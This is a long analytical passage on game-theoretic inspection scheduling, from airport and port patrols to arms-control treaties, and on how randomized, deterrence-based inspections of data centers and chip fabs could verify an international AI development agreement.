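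Each PROTECT port schedule sets the time a patrol starts, the infrastructure it visits and what the crew does there. When the Coast Guard extended the system to ferries, both the targets and the patrol boats were moving. If a boat can be in any of 10 places at each of 12 moments, it has 10¹² possible routes, far too many to list. Tambe's group instead computed the probability of each move from one place and moment to the next. There are at most 1,100 such moves in this example, and the group proved that this method does not reduce the quality of the solution.

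Police can also override ARMOR's schedule by requiring a checkpoint, for instance when the governor is flying, or by forbidding one. Tambe and colleagues caution that such constraints can produce a poor schedule, because users can't easily see how fixing one checkpoint changes the protection everywhere else. An inspectorate director who insisted on visiting the same data center every spring would create the same risk.

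After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, Tambe's group worked on random police checkpoints for the city. The group eventually solved a problem with 20,000 roads and 15 checkpoints in under 20 minutes, but the system was not adopted. Tambe says the researchers could not build trust with the police because they had not immersed themselves in police work there. In Los Angeles, they worked closely with officers on the ground.

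Several of the systems lasted for years. Tambe told Route Fifty in 2016 (*Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security*) that all the applications were still in use and that ARMOR had moved to Armorway, a company run by his former students. Perrault and colleagues report that the airport police used ARMOR for about ten years and that IRIS was still running in 2020. Tambe's later slides give PROTECT's dates as 2011 to 2017. GUARDS seems to have made less progress. Pita, Tambe and colleagues reported in *GUARDS* that the TSA was testing the system at an undisclosed airport and intended to use it nationwide if the test succeeded. An and Tambe were still awaiting further results when they wrote their later survey.

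### Evidence that patrols became less predictable

Researchers can check how predictable a schedule is without waiting for an attack.

The clearest example is Boston, where the Coast Guard began using PROTECT in April 2011. Tambe compares the number of patrols in each area on each day of the week before and after the change. He reports a 350% increase in the defender's expected payoff. Perrault and colleagues conclude from some of the Coast Guard's data, which it released, that patrols became less predictable.

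The 350% figure for Boston comes from applying the model's payoffs and its assumptions about the attacker to the two sets of patrols, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone ever considered an attack there. The percentage also depends on where the payoff scale starts. If the defender's average payoff rises from 2 to 9, the increase is 350%. Adding 10 to all of the defender's payoffs changes nobody's best choice, but the average then rises from 12 to 19, an increase of only 58%. The Boston figure therefore supports the claim that the schedules improved by the model's own standard, but its size means little.

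The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers examine the port from an enemy's point of view. Such a team can notice weaknesses that the model leaves out, such as a boat crew always refueling at the same dock. But its members know they are in an exercise, so their view of whether an attack looks attractive is an informed opinion about deterrence.

Other systems have been compared with human schedulers, though none of the comparisons involved a real attacker. Tambe reports that IRIS outperformed an expert human over six months, and Perrault and colleagues report that the TSA evaluated the system independently and found it useful. On the Los Angeles trains, TRUSTS outperformed human experts in a test of scheduling 90 officers. These results are consistent with a long-standing complaint that people are bad at being random. Tambe and colleagues note that scheduling by hand is also a heavy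 burden on the people who do it.

### Evidence from offenders caught

The best field experiment tested patrols against fare evasion on Los Angeles trains. Over 21 days in 2013, the system alternated between patrols scheduled by TRUSTS and patrols scheduled by a rival method, under conditions that Tambe describes as identical. The rival method was a random schedule that officers could improve using their knowledge of the current situation (Kraus 2016, *Human-Agent Decision-making*). The TRUSTS patrols still did better by a statistically significant margin, recording more captures, warnings and violations per half hour of patrolling.

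Kraus, who took part in the project, considers TRUSTS the only one of the systems that anyone had truly evaluated in the field. The trial had a fair comparison and plenty of offences to count. TRUSTS also outperformed a schedule that experienced officers could adjust, which was harder to beat than a purely random one would have been.

But catching more evaders is different from deterring them. Suppose a patrol checks 500 passengers. If 4% are traveling without a ticket, it catches 20. If word of better patrols persuades most evaders to pay and the share falls to 1%, the same patrol catches only five. A drop in captures could therefore be a sign of deterrence. The trial also lasted only 21 days, so riders had little time to learn the new odds and change their habits. The result shows that TRUSTS sent officers to where evaders were, which is useful, but it is little guide to what a patient,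 well-informed adversary would do.

A smaller Metro trial tested patrols against ordinary crime such as phone theft. It ran for two days, with two teams of two officers on a two-hour patrol of seven stations. The officers wrote five citations and made two arrests, and they could follow the schedule easily. The trial had no comparison group, so it could test only whether the method was practical.

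The airport evidence is weaker still. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) note that police reported more arrests for drugs and concealed firearms after ARMOR's introduction. Tambe lists six weapons finds in January 2009, including one of 16 handguns and 1,000 rounds of ammunition, but labels this evidence "not controlled", in contrast to the Metro trial. The rise might be due to better-placed checkpoints, officers searching more thoroughly because they were part of a new program, or more people carrying weapons. The experts had also set ARMOR's payoffs with terrorist attacks in mind, so a rise in drug seizures is a by-product and does not show how well the system protects against such attacks. The Coast Guard likewise reported more illicit activity in port after it adopted PROTECT, with no additional resources, but this too could reflect either better detection or more offences.

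The ranger trials were larger and had better measurements. In the first, rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda patrolled two 9-square-kilometer areas that they had rarely visited but that the model had marked as poaching hotspots. In one month they found three sets of snares, a better result than in 91% of earlier months. They also found a poached elephant.

The next test lasted eight months and compared 27 areas, some with a high predicted risk and others with a low one. Rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometer walked in the high-risk areas, according to Perrault and colleagues. Dividing by distance matters because rangers who walk further will find more snares even if the predictions are worthless. The test strongly supports the predictions, but it does not show whether randomized patrols reduced poaching.

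Tambe reports that rangers in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary removed 521 snares a month using PAWS in 2019, compared with 101 a month in 2018. This before-and-after comparison does not establish that PAWS caused the fivefold rise, because the total would also rise if rangers patrolled more or poachers set more snares. Whatever the explanation, the work has value because every removed snare may save an animal. An AI inspectorate could not measure its success by counting the violations it finds, because discovering even one prohibited training run might end the agreement.

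### Why quiet years show little about deterrence

Kraus writes that researchers struggled to evaluate the earlier systems because they could not run controlled experiments against real terrorists, and because the practical constraints of live security operations made it hard to compare two schedules side by side. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, add that the usual tests in computer science, such as running time and proofs of optimality, may be largely irrelevant to whether a security system reduces risk.

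The absence of attacks is weak evidence that a security program works. Suppose an airport would suffer one serious attack every 20 years on average, with attacks arriving at random. Even a useless program would then have a 61% chance of seeing no attack in its first ten years, while a program that halved the rate of attacks would have a 78% chance. Ten years without an attack are only about 1.3 times as likely under the good program as under the useless one, so they should hardly change an evaluator's view. Under the useless program, the chance of having seen no attack would fall to 5% only after about 60 years.

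Real cases are harder, because nobody knows the original rate of attacks and it changes with world events. An attacker who gives up one target may also move to another. If terrorists avoided Los Angeles airport because of ARMOR and attacked a shopping center instead, the airport's record would look excellent but the city would be no safer.

AI inspections would have the same shortage of cases, and violations would be harder to count because a successful secret training run, unlike an attack on an airport, is not a public event. A decade without a discovered violation could mean that the schedule deterred every state, that no state wanted to cheat, or that one cheated and the inspectors missed it. The inspectorate could still measure how predictable its schedule is, as the Coast Guard did, and plant violations to estimate the probability of detection per visit.

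### The claim of $100 million saved

Descriptions of these systems sometimes credit them with savings of more than $100 million. The main figures behind such claims come from the Center for Risk and Economic Analysis of Threats and Emergencies (CREATE), a research center at the University of Southern California that the Department of Homeland Security funds. von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, estimate the net benefit of each product as follows:

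| System | Cost, in 2017 dollars | Median estimate of net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.75 million | $529.8 million |
| PROTECT | $0.71 million | $35.5 million |
| ARMOR | $1.06 million | $29.0 million |

The total is about $594 million, well over the claimed amount, but 89% of it comes from IRIS, the system for scheduling air marshals. The other two systems together reach only $64.5 million, so the claim depends on the air marshal estimate.

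A net benefit can also include more than money saved. Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, places ARMOR among the products that cut costs at the same level of risk. PROTECT is among those that increase security at the same cost, so the analysts put a dollar value on reduced vulnerability, and its $35 million net benefit does not mean that any budget fell by that amount.

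To estimate ARMOR's value, Maya assumes that the airport police would have needed four teams without the software and needed two with it. Four teams cost $5.39 million a year at regular pay. With some overtime included, halving the number of teams saves $3.03 million a year. Seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000, for a total of about $3.18 million a year, or $31.8 million over ten years. After subtracting costs and allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the analysts get a median of $29.0 million.

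Staffing thus accounts for 95% of the benefit, but that share depends on the judgement that two teams with ARMOR protect the airport as well as four without it, which the field evidence cannot establish. The calculation also seems to contain an error. It describes 15 additional drug seizures a year worth $1,000 each, which would be $15,000, but uses $130,000. The difference is $1.15 million over ten years, too little to affect the overall result.

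For PROTECT, the analysts counted six past years and four future ones. If Tambe's dates of 2011 to 2017 mean that its use ended in 2017, PROTECT was not used in those four future years.

CREATE had also helped fund the development of ARMOR, the software it was evaluating. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues describe such studies as suitable for order-of-magnitude estimates and report that peer reviewers viewed the analyses favorably. *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020) is more cautious, describing estimates of security benefits as "fraught with uncertainty" and the data as sparse. The software seems to have been cheap, and it probably paid for itself many times over if it let even a few officers do other work, but the evidence does not support $100 million as a measured saving.

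### How treaty inspectorates choose sites

States negotiated the rules for arms inspections knowing that they would receive inspectors as well as send them, so the rules limit how often inspectors may come. The basic security game does not include limits of this kind. Three treaty systems choose sites within such limits in different ways.

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 to February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, and the other eight were for places without deployed weapons, such as storage and repair facilities. The inspecting side had to give at least 32 hours' notice before arriving in the country, but it named the site only after its team had landed.

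The treaty let the inspecting government choose which sites to visit. A government could have used a security game to allocate its 18 visits a year among the other side's bases. It would have needed two separate calculations because it could not move an unused visit from a storage facility to a base. A fixed annual quota also makes random selection less effective toward the end of the year. Once a side has used its ten visits to bases, the other side knows that no more will come until the next treaty year. The inspecting side can avoid this by holding back a visit until the last weeks, which leaves one fewer for the rest of the year.

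The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to a security game, because it requires a weighted lottery for some sites. These are ordinary chemical plants that do not produce the dangerous chemicals on the treaty's lists but might have the equipment to do so. The staff of the OPCW, the organization that enforces the convention, run the lottery. The weights must take account of an equitable geographical distribution of inspections, what the staff know about each plant and its activities, and proposals from member states. The host country receives 120 hours' notice.

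A security game should account for what is known about a plant, since this affects what a violation there would be worth. It should not account for geographical distribution, which can pull inspections away from the plants where a violation is most attractive. The convention also allows no more than two inspections a year at any plant of this kind. For each country, the combined annual limit for these plants and those that make the least restricted listed chemicals is three inspections plus 5% of the number of such plants, or 20 if that is lower.

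These ceilings treat large and small industries very differently:

| Plants declared by the country | Maximum inspections a year | Highest average rate per plant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 200 | 13 | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

If a violation were worth the same at every plant, a cheating government with 1,000 plants could face at most a tenth of the highest average risk of inspection per plant possible for a government with 20. The ceiling protects large chemical industries from disruption and stops one country from taking up most of the inspectors' time. In a security game, by contrast, having many attractive sites is a reason for a country to get more visits. An AI agreement with the same formula would give the lightest coverage per site to the countries with the most data centers.

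The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, sets a ceiling on routine inspection at each type of facility. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling is 30 × √E person-days a year, where E measures the plant's inventory or annual throughput of nuclear material, whichever is greater. For plutonium, E is the weight in kilograms. A plant with 400 kg therefore has a ceiling of 600 person-days, and one with 1,600 kg, four times as much, has a ceiling of 1,200. The ceiling for a plant of this type is never below 450 person-days.

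The amount of material is a rough guide to what a state could gain from a violation, so this rule partly follows the logic of a security game. But a security game would direct visits according to each state's expected gain, while this rule applies the same formula to every state, whatever its reasons for wanting a weapon. Countries with large civilian nuclear industries therefore have the highest ceilings even if nobody suspects them. Equal treatment makes the system easier for governments to accept.

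The agreement normally requires 24 hours' notice for routine inspections of these sensitive plants and a week for most others. It also allows the IAEA to make some routine inspections without notice, chosen by random sampling. At some fuel factories, inspectors combine short-notice random visits with a "mailbox" system, in which the operator must record shipments and receipts of material in a log it cannot change, before it knows whether inspectors will come. This satisfies the basic game's requirement that the inspected side commit before it learns the result of the draw.

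The IAEA also reduces the need for visits by leaving cameras and seals in place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that this is typical of international institutions, which use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of treaties under which states inspect each other. The network that detects nuclear tests has 337 facilities. States that inspect each other rely more on their own satellites and other intelligence. In the 33 treaties in the Uppsala data, all ten clauses that forbid interference with such intelligence and all seven that forbid concealment from it appear in treaties between two countries. A treaty among many countries that protected satellite images of data centers or power use would therefore be new.

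Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on service for a loss of expertise. Regular turnover would be especially damaging for AI inspections, where methods will need constant revision. They expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work.

Many treaties also provide for challenge inspections, in which one government accuses another of a violation and asks for an inspection. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, governments have historically not used this right when a great power backed the suspected violator. Under their plan, anomalies would trigger visits automatically, without an accusation. A lottery offers a similar political advantage, because inspectors can visit a powerful country's data center without any government accusing it.

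## How much detection deters a state

The attacker in the basic game always attacks somewhere, so the defender can only limit the damage. A state can instead keep the agreement. If inspections make every possible violation worth less than compliance, a state that weighs its gains against its losses will comply.

### The deterrence threshold

Let G be the state's gain from a violation that inspectors miss, and L its loss from one that they detect. Both compare the outcome with compliance, which therefore counts as zero. If inspectors detect the violation with probability P, it is worth (1 − P) × G − P × L to the state on average. That value is zero when

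P = G / (G + L)

and negative at any higher probability. This value of P is the deterrence threshold. If the state could lose as much as it could gain, inspectors need a 50% chance of detection. If the loss is four times the gain, 20% is enough, and if the gain is four times the loss, they need 80%.

In the five-site example, a detected violation costs the state 10 at every site. With one visit per period, the best schedule still leaves the state an expected gain of 2.53, so it violates. Full deterrence would take the following:

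| Site | Gain from an undetected violation | Deterrence threshold | Visits per period if a visit always detects | Visits per period if a visit detects half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 8 | 44.4% | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 6 | 37.5% | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 4 | 28.6% | 0.286 | 0.571 |
| 5 | 2 | 16.7% | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Total | | | 1.77 | 3.54 |

The best one-visit schedule leaves out site 5, but full deterrence requires a visit there every six periods on average, because the state will cheat if it still stands to gain from even one violation.

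With 1.70 visits per period, the state still expects to gain 0.22 from a violation and goes ahead, but with 1.80 it complies everywhere. No real inspector knows G and L this precisely, so planning for more than the minimum would be sensible. A surplus also lets the inspector choose among schedules, since any that meets the threshold at every site deters violations. The game theorist Marc Kilgour called this range of schedules the "cone of deterrence", according to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020). The inspector could, for example, use spare visits to satisfy a rule about geographical balance without weakening deterrence.

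If a visit detects a violation only half the time, inspectors must visit site 1 in every period to deter a violation there. If the chance of detection is any lower, one visit per period is not enough. If it is 40%, a second visit in the same period would raise the overall chance to 64%, but only if the two teams miss things independently. Two teams with the same instruments might miss the same hidden training run.

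The threshold also differs from state to state. If an inspectorate aims for a 50% chance of detection everywhere, a state that could gain 5 and lose 10 is deterred at 33%, so some of the effort there is unnecessary. A state that could gain 30 and lose 10 is deterred only at 75%, so it will cheat. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a dispute at the IAEA over this point. They argue that choosing a detection probability for a single state is equivalent to judging what it could gain and lose, but that this equivalence fails for several states with different incentives. When IAEA administrators tried to choose a detection probability anyway, the statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

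### When to inspect

Mathematicians studied inspection under arms control agreements more than four decades before the first security game went into use at an airport. In 1962 Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed a game in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes and extends this game. The inspector decides when to inspect rather than where, and the state can count the visits as they happen.

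Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in three months, and the state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. If the inspector chooses each month with probability one third, the state can wait until the third month. With probability two thirds, the inspection has already taken place by then, and the state can safely violate. Otherwise, it complies. This plan gives the state 0.67 on average.

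The inspector does better with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. The state's expected payoff is then 0.5 whether it violates at once or waits, and no other schedule can push that payoff lower. The last month gets a higher probability because the state risks being caught as long as the visit is unused, but can violate freely afterwards. An inspector with an annual quota, like the one in New START, has the same reason to hold back a visit.

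Von Stengel gives a general formula. If the loss from a detected violation equals the gain from an undetected one, an inspector with n periods and m inspections left should inspect now with probability s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) is the number of ways to choose at most m periods out of n. For three inspections in twelve months, the probability in the first month is 67/299, or 22%, a little less than the 25% from an even spread. The inspector recalculates the probability each month from the months and inspections that remain.

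The inspector can use the same formula against a state that plans several violations, even if the state values them differently. Von Stengel's example is a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb. A state that diverts AI chips in batches might likewise gain most from the batch that makes a large training run possible. The inspector doesn't need to know how many batches the state has already diverted, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to the state's reward for it. Von Stengel proved that otherwise the best inspection schedule would depend on how many violations the state still intends.

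### Why it helps to announce the odds

In 1966 Michael Maschler made two changes to Dresher's game. He assumed that a detected violation is bad for the inspector as well as the state, because it means the agreement has failed. He also let the inspector announce its odds of inspecting in advance and commit to them, which the literature calls inspector leadership.

A game with two months and one inspection shows the effect. The state violates at most once. As before, it gets 1 for an undetected violation and −1 for a detected one. The inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one.

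Suppose first that the inspector announces nothing. If the inspector were sure that the state would comply in the first month, it would save its visit for the second. But a state that expected this could safely violate in the first month, so certain compliance is not stable. In the Nash equilibrium, the inspector visits in the first month with probability one third, and the state violates in that month with probability two thirds. The state also violates in the second month if it complied in the first and the inspector has already used the visit. Overall, the state violates with probability 78%, and the inspector loses 0.67 on average.

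Now suppose the inspector publicly commits to the same odds. The state expects to gain one third whether it violates in the first month or waits to see if the visit takes place. The inspector can make waiting strictly better by raising the odds very slightly above one third, so the state complies in the first month. Two times out of three, the inspector still has its visit for the second month, and the state complies then too. Otherwise the inspector has already used its visit, and the state violates. Announcing the odds cuts the frequency of violations from 78% to 33% and halves the inspector's average loss, although the odds of inspection have hardly changed.

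The difference is that the committed inspector makes the visit even when it expects to find nothing. Without a commitment, it would be tempted to save the visit, and the state could exploit that. A public promise may not be enough, because other governments cannot check whether a secret draw used the promised odds. Von Stengel refers to a roulette wheel or similar device with verifiable probabilities. He also suggests that a treaty could fix an overall inspection frequency instead of a number of visits. That would remove the weakness in the example, because the state would never reach a month when it knew no visit could come.

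Concealing how good its instruments are may also hurt an inspector, because a state that underestimates them may cheat when accurate information would have deterred it. In *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, McCann and Dahan studied smugglers who hide goods in several places while inspectors search with equipment of varying quality. They found that the inspector gains nothing by concealing its detection capabilities. But their smugglers always hide everything they have, rather than choosing whether to comply, so the result doesn't cover deterrence.

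Leadership does not help in every inspection game. Avenhaus and Krieger write that it has no effect in zero-sum games and makes little difference when the only possible error is to miss a violation. This seems to contradict the two-month example, in which leadership helps even though no visit misses a violation. The difference probably arises because in many of their games the state decides at the start whether to violate at all. If it decides to comply, the inspector loses nothing by carrying out its visits and isn't tempted to save them. In Maschler's game, a visit to a compliant state uses up a scarce resource, so the inspector is tempted to save its visits. False alarms create a similar temptation.

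### False alarms

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the research that grew out of this early work on arms control, including applications in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The working paper for that survey, *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995), treats an inspection as an extension of a statistical test. A test can err by missing a violation or by raising an alarm when the state has complied.

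Suppose inspectors compare a data center's power readings with its declared use and calculate a score. The score averages 0 if the state complies and 2 if it is running a forbidden training job, and in both cases it varies around the average with a standard deviation of 1. Inspectors raise the alarm if the score exceeds a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more violations but also raises more false alarms:

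| Cutoff | Violations detected | False alarms when the state complies |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 15.9% |

In the five-site example, with a cutoff of 2, a visit to a site where there is a violation detects it half the time, so full deterrence takes 3.54 visits a month, or about 42 a year. Even if the state always complies, the inspectors will raise about one false alarm a year. A cutoff of 1 lowers the number of visits to about 25 a year but raises the number of false alarms to about four a year.

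False alarms also make deterrence harder because they lower the value of compliance. If a compliant state faces a false alarm with probability α and loses f from each one, compliance is worth −αf instead of zero, and the threshold rises to (G + αf) / (G + L). With G and L both at 10, f at 4 and a 25% chance of a false alarm, inspectors need a 55% chance of detection instead of 50%. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that the two sides can always resolve a false alarm, so the state loses only a fixed amount. If the inspectors cannot tell a false alarm from a true one, a compliant state may suffer the full penalty, and f rises to L.

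If deterrence works, the state complies and every alarm is false. An inspector who believes the state is complying has a reason to raise the cutoff for an alarm, to avoid the embarrassment of a false one. But a state that expects this will start to cheat. The inspector removes that temptation by committing to the cutoff as well as the odds of a visit. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that where false alarms are unavoidable, such leadership may induce a state to comply when it otherwise would not.

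Medical and biological researchers set the false alarm rate by convention. An inspectorate must consider that accusing a state can have serious consequences for both sides, so a convention such as 5% would have no particular justification for data center inspections.

### How quickly inspectors must detect a violation

A state may gain more the longer a violation goes undetected, which the analysis so far has ignored. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a year that ends with a thorough inventory, which always reveals a violation. The state gains a fixed amount for each quarter before detection and then incurs a penalty. If there is no inspection before the inventory, the state can start on the first day and gain for all four quarters, so only a penalty larger than that total gain deters it.

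One surprise visit can lower this requirement considerably. If the inspector visits at the end of the first, second or third quarter, with probabilities of one third, one half and one sixth, the state can expect at most 1.83 quarters before detection, whenever it starts violating. A penalty worth two quarters of gain, previously too small, now deters it. If the visit misses a violation half the time, the expected delay under the best schedule rises to 2.67 quarters and the same penalty is no longer enough.

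In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies this concern with time to an AI agreement in which two countries pause the development of more capable AI but continue safety research. One country is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes development, which Gan calls a breakout, it reaches the leader's level after 12 months. Catching up takes longer than the original six-month lead because the follower at first progresses mostly by absorbing the leader's knowledge, and there is less left to absorb as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to detect the breakout and restart its own program, which Gan calls the response window.

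Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if the other side detects it in time and restarts. The deterrence threshold is therefore a detection probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

Gan assumes that evidence of a breakout turns up at random, at a constant rate of m findings a month. The probability of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this probability to reach 32% in 12 months, m must be about 0.032, which makes the average wait for a finding about 31 months. With these payoffs, that rate is enough to deter a country because the country loses more than twice as much from detection as it gains from success.

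A rate of findings can be converted into a number of visits. Suppose a breakout happens at one site, visits are the only way to detect it, and each visit has a 50% chance of detecting it. The inspector then needs about a 6.3% chance of visiting that site each month. If the breakout could be at any of 100 equally attractive sites, the inspector needs to make about 6.3 visits a month in total.

With detection at the deterrence threshold, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The threshold removes the incentive to cheat, but it offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds or wants superiority more than the inspector assumed. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. The two countries in Gan's example would reject that rate. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, and monitoring reduces each country's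 payoff by 27 times the monthly rate of findings, so neither would accept a rate above 0.056. At that rate, they would detect a breakout within 12 months only 49% of the time.

The required rate also rises during the pause. The countries stop developing more capable AI, but they continue to install chips, and Gan assumes that their computing capacity doubles every six months. A breakout that starts later has more chips behind it and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. The response window therefore shrinks even though the leader's advantage in capability stays the same:

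| Months since the pause began | Response window, in months | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the payoff falls below 1.0 and both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs one month to restart its program, the limit falls to 14.8 months. Rivals that are closer together have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterrence requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the first day.

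Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also writes that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control. In the game, every finding is true and public, and a country that breaks out cannot stop and hide the evidence. Gan sets the leader's own window for a breakout at 12 months. If that window shrinks as well, the agreement may last only 12.4 months.

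The most important assumption is that overtaking the leader, even temporarily, is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after the scheduled restart. If all that matters is reaching that level first, a follower's breakout would achieve little and hardly need deterring. The window shrinks whether or not overtaking is decisive, as long as capability stands still while the stock of chips grows, so a limit on new chips would slow the shrinking.

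### Would anyone punish a great power?

All these thresholds depend on L, the loss after detection. Inspectors can report a violation, but other governments have to impose most of that loss, and doing so may hurt them too.

*Audit Games* (2013), by Jeremiah Blocki and colleagues, models organizations such as hospitals and banks that check whether their staff misuse personal records. The organization, as defender, chooses how severely to punish violations as well as where to look for them. Severe punishment deters more but also harms the organization. The equations multiply the probability of inspection by the severity of punishment, which makes the best combination harder to compute than a schedule for a fixed penalty.

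The five-site example shows how severity can replace visits:

| State's loss from a detected violation | Visits per period for full deterrence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 0.64 |

Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduces the number of visits needed for deterrence by 0.79, while raising it from 20 to 40, an increase four times as large, reduces it by only 0.47. If harsher penalties have drawbacks, then beyond some point adding visits is a better way to deter.

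A hospital can adopt a disciplinary policy and follow it, but governments find this harder. They decide whether to accept the harm that punishing would do to them only after a violation has happened, when punishment can no longer prevent it. The inspected state can anticipate their reluctance, which the history of challenge inspections already shows.

Suppose that other governments respond to a detected violation with probability r, and that without a response the state continues and keeps its gain. The deterrence threshold becomes G / (r × (G + L)). If governments respond half the time, full deterrence in the five-site example takes 3.54 visits per period, the same as if each visit missed half of violations. If governments respond less than half the time, inspectors cannot deter a violation at site 1 even if they always detect it.

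Deterrence is easier if detection alone makes the state stop. The threshold is then G / (G + rL), and a 50% chance of a response has the same effect as cutting the penalty from 10 to 5, so deterrence takes 2.56 visits. But inspectors cannot switch off a data center in a great power, so whether the training run stops would depend on the government that ordered it.

In Gan's model, other countries can penalize a violator by ending their own restraint, without having to coerce it. This makes the penalty L more credible against a great power, provided that the country that detects the breakout would prefer to restart development. In Gan's example it would, because restarting recovers strategic control worth 1.2, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, while the extra development costs and added danger come to 0.8.

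The answer changes if a race is more dangerous. The scenario behind Gan's simulations puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80% if both countries race from the start of the pause. That risk makes an agreement valuable, but it also means the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. Its threat to restart is therefore empty, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive.

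Ending the agreement is also a disproportionate response to a small violation. A government might restart its program after discovering a secret frontier training run, but it would be less likely to after finding a few hundred uncounted chips. A state that understood this could cheat in small steps, each too minor to provoke a response.

Another way to increase L is to make compliance more valuable. Gan considers an agreement that also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and estimates that this would cut the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, a cut of that size raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers the deterrence threshold from 32% to about 27%. The agreement then lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9, with no harsher penalty.

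## Dividing visits among data centers, fabs and monitoring layers

To apply a security game to an AI agreement, an inspectorate has to specify the sites, payoffs and detection probabilities. It also has to know how far its teams must travel and which sites they are qualified to inspect.

### What goes on the list

| Site | Possible violation | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | Running a forbidden training job, or moving chips elsewhere | Number of chips, serial numbers, activity logs |
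| Fab or packaging plant | Shipping chips without counting them | Production, stock and shipments |
| Monitoring equipment | Disabling or deceiving a camera, seal or sensor | Signs of tampering |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through their narrow supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centers, which may be hard to find. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared data center and install cameras to show that none leave.

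The value of a violation depends on the size of the site and on the rule it would break. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest that their agreement allows. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would need 12 days and 10,000 little more than one day. Either center could easily break that limit, so the larger one is not ten times as useful to a violator. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach it and 10,000 about four months, so the larger center would matter far more.

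A 12-day run could also start and finish between two monthly visits. Inspectors would then detect it only if it left traces the state could not erase, such as entries in a chip's activity log.

### An invented example with 85 sites

Suppose a state has 20 large data centers, 60 medium ones and 5 fabs. The state gains 10 from an undetected violation at a large center, 4 at a medium one and 12 at a fab, and loses 10 from a detected violation at any site. A visit detects a violation with probability 0.6 at a data center and 0.8 at a fab. All of these numbers are invented.

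The deterrence threshold for each type of site, divided by the detection probability per visit, gives the number of visits that each site needs per period:

| Type of site | Number | Deterrence threshold | Visits needed per site | Visits needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data center | 20 | 50.0% | 0.83 | 16.7 |
| Medium data center | 60 | 28.6% | 0.48 | 28.6 |
| Fab | 5 | 54.5% | 0.68 | 3.4 |
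| All sites | 85 | | | 48.6 |

The rows don't sum exactly because of rounding. If a period is a month, full deterrence takes about 580 visits a year, roughly a fifth of the verification activities the IAEA carries out worldwide.

With only 30 visits per period, the inspector can allocate them by lowering the state's payoffs at the most attractive sites together. About 13.2 visits go to large data centers, 13.9 to medium ones and 2.8 to fabs. Each large center has a 66% chance of a visit, each medium center 23% and each fab 57%. The state's best payoff is 2.05, so it still violates. Dividing the 30 visits equally among the 85 sites would leave the state with a best payoff of 5.79.

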